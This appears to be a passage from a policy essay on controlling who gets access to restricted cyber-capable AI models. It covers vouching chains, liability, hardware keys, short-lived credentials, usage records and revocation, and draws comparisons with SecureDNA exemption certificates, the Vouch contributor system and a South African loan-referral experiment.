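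The shortest chain is direct enrolment, in which every user applies to the developer. Approval can take only hours. AppSec Santa (2026), a one-person research practice, applied to an earlier version of Anthropic's programme at noon and was approved by 3:27 that afternoon. Fast approval helps defenders, but nobody can learn much about a stranger's intentions in an afternoon, and an administrator who has worked with a tester for three years has better evidence.

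Examining everyone properly would also take a lot of work. If 100 organisations each filled 75 seats and a reviewer spent an hour on each user, the reviews would take one person more than four years. A reasonable compromise is for administrators to choose the users and for the developer to check each user's identity. The developer could then notice when someone whose access it had revoked at one firm turned up at another.

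A gatekeeper can also limit what a voucher may vouch for. Debian's manual for sq, a PGP program, gives the example of a bank that certifies keys. A user can tell sq to accept the bank's certifications only for addresses at the bank's own domain. Anthropic asks for something similar at its two higher tiers, where organisations must attest that users have accounts on the organisation's domain. This limit is weaker than the one on the bank, since the organisation decides who gets an address and may well give one to a contractor.

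### Giving vouchers a stake

Vouchers who stand to lose something may choose people more carefully, and may also monitor them more closely afterwards. Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015), in *Referrals*, separated the two effects in an experiment with Opportunity, a South African lender.

Between February 2008 and July 2009, Opportunity gave 4,408 borrowers a card to pass to a friend who might want a loan. For most of the study, the referrer could earn 100 rand, or about $12. Opportunity chose at random whether to promise this bonus for a friend who got a loan or only for a friend who repaid one on time.

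245 friends got loans. Opportunity then phoned the referrers and surprised about half of them with new terms. Some who had been waiting for their friend to repay got their bonus immediately, so they no longer had a financial reason to care about repayment. Some who had already earned the bonus learned that they would get another 100 rand if their friend repaid.

| What the referrer expected when choosing a friend | What the referrer heard after the friend got a loan | Friends who still owed money at the end of the loan | Loans the lender wrote off |
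|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus if the friend gets a loan | No change | 20.6% | 15.5% |
| Bonus if the friend repays | Bonus paid now, whatever happens | 22.6% | 18.8% |
| Bonus if the friend gets a loan | Second bonus if the friend repays | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| Bonus if the friend repays | No change | 15.2% | 9.2% |

Referrers in the top two rows had no financial reason to press their friends to repay, so the difference between those rows comes from whom they chose. Those who expected to earn the bonus only if the loan was repaid chose people who did slightly worse, though the gap is small enough to be chance. Referrers in the bottom two rows still had money at stake after the loan began. Across all four groups, having money at stake reduced write-offs by about ten percentage points.

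The experiment doesn't rule out that referrers can pick good borrowers. With so few loans, the estimated effect of choosing has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a useful improvement. Referrers did seem to try, since those who expected the bonus only for repayment were more likely to pick colleagues or people from church over relatives. Bryan and colleagues suggest that the lender's credit checks may already have picked up whatever the referrers knew.

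If the same is true of AI access, an administrator may add little to a developer's own checks by choosing users, but could still be valuable for supervising them. The stake might not have to be large. The bonus was worth only about 3% of an average loan, and Bryan and colleagues think social pressure explains at least part of its effect.

A lender can see when a borrower misses a payment, so a referrer gains nothing by hiding it. An AI developer, however, may not know that a tester has lent out a login unless the administrator reports it. An administrator who is liable for the lending can stop it or cover it up, and covering it up may be easier. Liability is therefore much more useful if the developer also has records that the administrator can't alter.

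Under OpenAI's contract, the customer's liability, described earlier, stays unlimited even if the customer promptly reports a lent login. OpenAI can also suspend or end access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary. It could encourage reports by capping liability for customers who report a problem within a day or so of discovering it.

### Credentials that expire or resist copying

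An attacker who steals a password can use it from anywhere and sell it to other people. A hardware security key, a small device that uses a stored secret to prove to a website that the owner is present, prevents most of this. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, nobody can copy the secret remotely. The key also checks that the site is genuine before responding, so a fake login page gets nothing useful.

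OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced that from June, individuals using the company's most permissive cyber models would need an account with no password login and no recovery by email or text message. Software passkeys were still allowed. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that individual members have needed a physical key since 1 September, and that those without one return to ordinary access. Yubico (2026), which makes the keys, confirmed that the rule took effect that day.

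This should make approved accounts harder to steal and resell. But a tester who wants to help a friend can sign in with the key and hand over the laptop. The rule also gives OpenAI less assurance about organisations, because the April announcement let them attest that their own login systems resisted phishing. Most seats are in organisations, so OpenAI relies on its customers' word for many of the accounts it most needs to protect.

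Software that uses a model often logs in with an access key (API key). Anthropic makes organisations at its lowest tier replace these keys at least every seven days. A thief who stole one at a random point in the week could use it for three and a half days on average, compared with about three weeks in the case described earlier. The rule would help less if the thief could steal the replacement the same way.

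From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys at this tier. It recommends the system it introduced in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). The customer's own login system confirms which program is requesting access, and Anthropic issues that program a short-lived credential with limited powers. This makes the login system another voucher, and an attacker who takes it over can get new credentials until someone notices.

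An expiring key also doesn't make anyone reconsider the approval behind it. A contractor whose job ended in March could keep getting fresh keys until December if nobody removes the account. A developer could close any seat that an administrator doesn't renew every three months. With 75 seats, that would mean 300 decisions a year, and a busy administrator would be tempted to approve them all at once.

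### Keeping records of use

Records help with misuse that credentials can't prevent, such as an approved tester attacking a company that never agreed to a test. They can also reveal problems that continuous vetting would miss, such as a borrowed login. For this reason, Anthropic keeps its members' data by default.

The privacy objection is serious because a penetration tester's requests may contain a client's source code and a list of unfixed flaws. A developer that stores such requests from thousands of organisations is an attractive target for attackers. The risk is realistic, since outside researchers got into some of Anthropic's systems in October.

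Anthropic limits its exemptions from data retention to internal work. It now accepts applications for some products that outside customers can operate, but only with data retention on. This distinction is sensible because strangers have more influence over what the model does in a product. But the exempt customers' own employees can still use the model without data retention.

Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. This would reduce the harm from a breach at Anthropic, but it could also leave the evidence with the organisation under suspicion, much as Danske's regulators relied on Danske's branch for information. The records would be far more useful if the organisation couldn't delete them and Anthropic could read them without asking first.

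A developer could instead keep only a count of each user's flagged requests and discard the text. An unusually high count would be a reason to ask questions. But a reviewer couldn't tell from the count whether the requests were part of an authorised test.

### Revocation

To revoke someone's access to a hosted model, the developer closes the account, cancels its keys and ends any open sessions. These steps don't affect a copy of the weights, which can run on hardware the developer doesn't control.

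The developer also has to decide whom to tell. The 2024 US rules on synthetic DNA offer a useful model. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a supplier had to promise that if it stopped following the rules, it would notify, within 72 hours, the federal agencies and federally funded customers to which it had sent its attestation. Those were the right people to tell because they had relied on the supplier's statement. However, the rules depended on the supplier to report itself, which is a weakness.

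An AI developer that revokes a user's access should tell the user's employer, any platform that handles the user's requests, and any other approved organisation where the user has a seat. If the user tested clients' networks, those clients may need to know as well. Rival developers would also benefit from a warning, but warning them carries the risk to wrongly accused users described earlier.

Revoking trust in a party is harder when that party has vouched for others. Suppose a developer stops trusting an accreditation body that vouched for 40 firms with 20 users each. The developer could move all 800 users to a lower level of access, rather than removing them or leaving their access unchanged, and give their firms 30 days to find another voucher or pass a direct check.

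Which vouches become suspect also depends on the reason for the revocation. If someone stole the accreditation body's login in May, only the vouches since May are suspect. If the body was taking bribes, the developer has to doubt all of them. To separate the suspect vouches from the sound ones, the developer needs a dated record of who vouched for whom, started before anything goes wrong.

Revocation can also be a way to attack someone. On the Cypherpunks mailing list, Stewart (1996) explained why the PGP key servers didn't remove a key when enough people called it invalid. Even if only people who had signed the key could vote, an attacker could sign it under many invented names to gain votes. This is a good argument for letting anyone report a problem but leaving the decision to the gatekeeper.

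### SecureDNA's exemption certificates

SecureDNA is a free system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. It normally flags dangerous sequences for the supplier to refuse, but some researchers need them for legitimate work. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how an approved researcher can get an exemption.

The exemption depends on a chain of digital certificates. The SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland certifies a national biosafety authority, which certifies local biosafety officers. The officers certify laboratory heads, who certify their researchers. The chain has four links, twice as many as in a typical AI programme. If each link were 95% reliable, the invented figure used earlier, all four would be sound about 81% of the time.

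SecureDNA partly offsets this depth by limiting each exemption to a list of organisms or genes that the laboratory may order. For example, a laboratory developing a poultry vaccine can get an exemption for dangerous strains of bird flu, but the exemption doesn't cover sequences unique to the 1918 pandemic virus. If someone uses one exemption to create another, the new one can cover only sequences in the original.

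Other limits apply when a researcher places an order. They have to prove their identity with a hardware key or a one-time code. With a laboratory exemption, the supplier may ship only to the laboratory's registered address. The system also notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. A researcher with bad intentions could still collect the parcel, but these three people would have had a chance to question the order.

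An AI developer could easily copy the notifications. If a tester's account made an especially dangerous kind of request, the system could alert the tester's manager and someone outside the team. The narrow lists would be harder to copy. SecureDNA can compare an order with a list of sequences, but a model may be unable to determine who owns the network it is testing. A developer could at least require testers to register their targets in advance and prove that the owners have agreed.

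*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes how SecureDNA handles expiry and revocation. Every certificate has a start date and an end date. The SecureDNA foundation sends the system's servers a list of the exemptions and other credentials it has revoked. Because the servers check each exemption when someone places an order, the supplier doesn't need to keep its own copy of the list.

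SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that it can revoke an entire chain of certificates at once. This is simple and thorough, but revoking a national authority's chain could cut off every approved laboratory in a country. The team didn't adopt the standard internet protocols for checking revoked certificates because they would have added to its workload. Replacing a root certificate is harder, since the foundation would have to issue new software to every user.

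Sherman and colleagues also found that a limit may do little if the people it applies to can set it. In the version they examined, each DNA supplier wrote its own daily limit on screening requests into its credential. SecureDNA's team said it relied mainly on monitoring to catch abuse, and its servers now impose their own limits. An AI developer should likewise enforce a seat limit in its own software instead of relying on the customer to count seats.

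Sherman and colleagues tested how the system's computers identify themselves and exchange messages. Their tests can't show how often a biosafety officer would approve a bad request, and nobody seems to have published a test of that. The system also has no control over suppliers that don't use it.

### Vouch

Vouch is a much simpler system for open-source projects. The developer Mitchell Hashimoto released it in February 2026 in response to a flood of poor AI-generated code (Rudra, 2026, *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*). Hashimoto explains that the effort of writing a contribution used to put off most unqualified people, but AI tools have removed that barrier (mitchellh, 2026, *Vouch*). With Vouch, a project can require newcomers to be vouched for before they contribute.

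By default, only people who already have a role in running the project can vouch. The newcomers they admit can't vouch for anyone, so the chain has only one link below the project's own team. Removing a newcomer is easy because they haven't brought in anyone else. The team can take a name off the list, or it can block the person by "denouncing" them, with or without a reason.

Cleaning up after a bad voucher is harder. The list is a plain text file with one username per line, with no expiry dates and no standard place to record who vouched for each person. If a project discovers that a team member has been admitting friends for money, it will have to search the file's history to find them, and may not find them all.

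Vouch also allows long chains to return, because projects can import each other's lists and automatically trust the people on them. In *7th February 2026*, Willison (2026) quotes Hashimoto, who leaves each project to decide who deserves a vouch because "I'm not the value police for the world." That is reasonable for separate projects, but a project that imports a list also accepts standards it didn't set. A careless or spiteful denunciation can spread the same way.

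Another developer, rosslazer, soon described in *Show HN* a program that collects Vouch lists from across GitHub, where many projects keep their code, and gives each person a score. Vouches from projects with more stars, a measure of popularity, count for more. The developer's next step was to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically. But a popular project may be careless about whom it vouches for, and a high score might only mean that several projects had copied the same list.

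These weaknesses matter less for Vouch than they would for a restricted AI model. A vouched contributor can only propose a change, and the project can still review and reject it. Because vouching only lets someone propose changes, Vouch would have done little to stop the XZ attacker, whose early contributions were good. An approved user of a restricted model gets the dangerous capability immediately, so an AI developer that copied Vouch's short list should not copy its shared lists.

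### What honest users pay

Direct enrolment delays honest users. If attackers break into a hospital's network on a Friday night, an administrator with a spare seat can add a colleague in minutes. If the colleague had to apply to Anthropic, Anthropic would aim to decide within two days at the lowest tier and two weeks at the next. A developer could let administrators add someone provisionally in an emergency and check that person afterwards.

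Unlimited liability may drive away careful customers. A medium-sized firm has assets to lose, and its lawyers may advise against signing. A cap based on contract size would keep more of these firms but leave OpenAI or the victims with more of the cost of a large attack.

Hardware keys are cheap, at about $20 to $30 each by Baum and colleagues' estimate. The bigger drawback is the risk of a lockout. If someone using OpenAI's strongest account protections loses every key and recovery code, support staff can't restore the account, so a freelancer could lose access halfway through a job. Replacing API keys with short-lived credentials is harder for small teams, which may not have anyone to set up the login system.

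Data retention is most awkward for firms that have promised to keep their clients' code private. Such a firm may have to choose between using the model and keeping the client unless it can get an exemption. A large company can probably negotiate one more easily than a three-person consultancy.

Revocation can punish a whole organisation for one person's mistake. At Anthropic's two higher tiers, a firm that goes over its seat limit loses the programme's access in every workspace until it removes someone. This gives firms a strong incentive to count carefully, but 75 testers could have to stop work because an administrator added a 76th. Blocking only the extra person would enforce the same limit and let the other 75 keep working.
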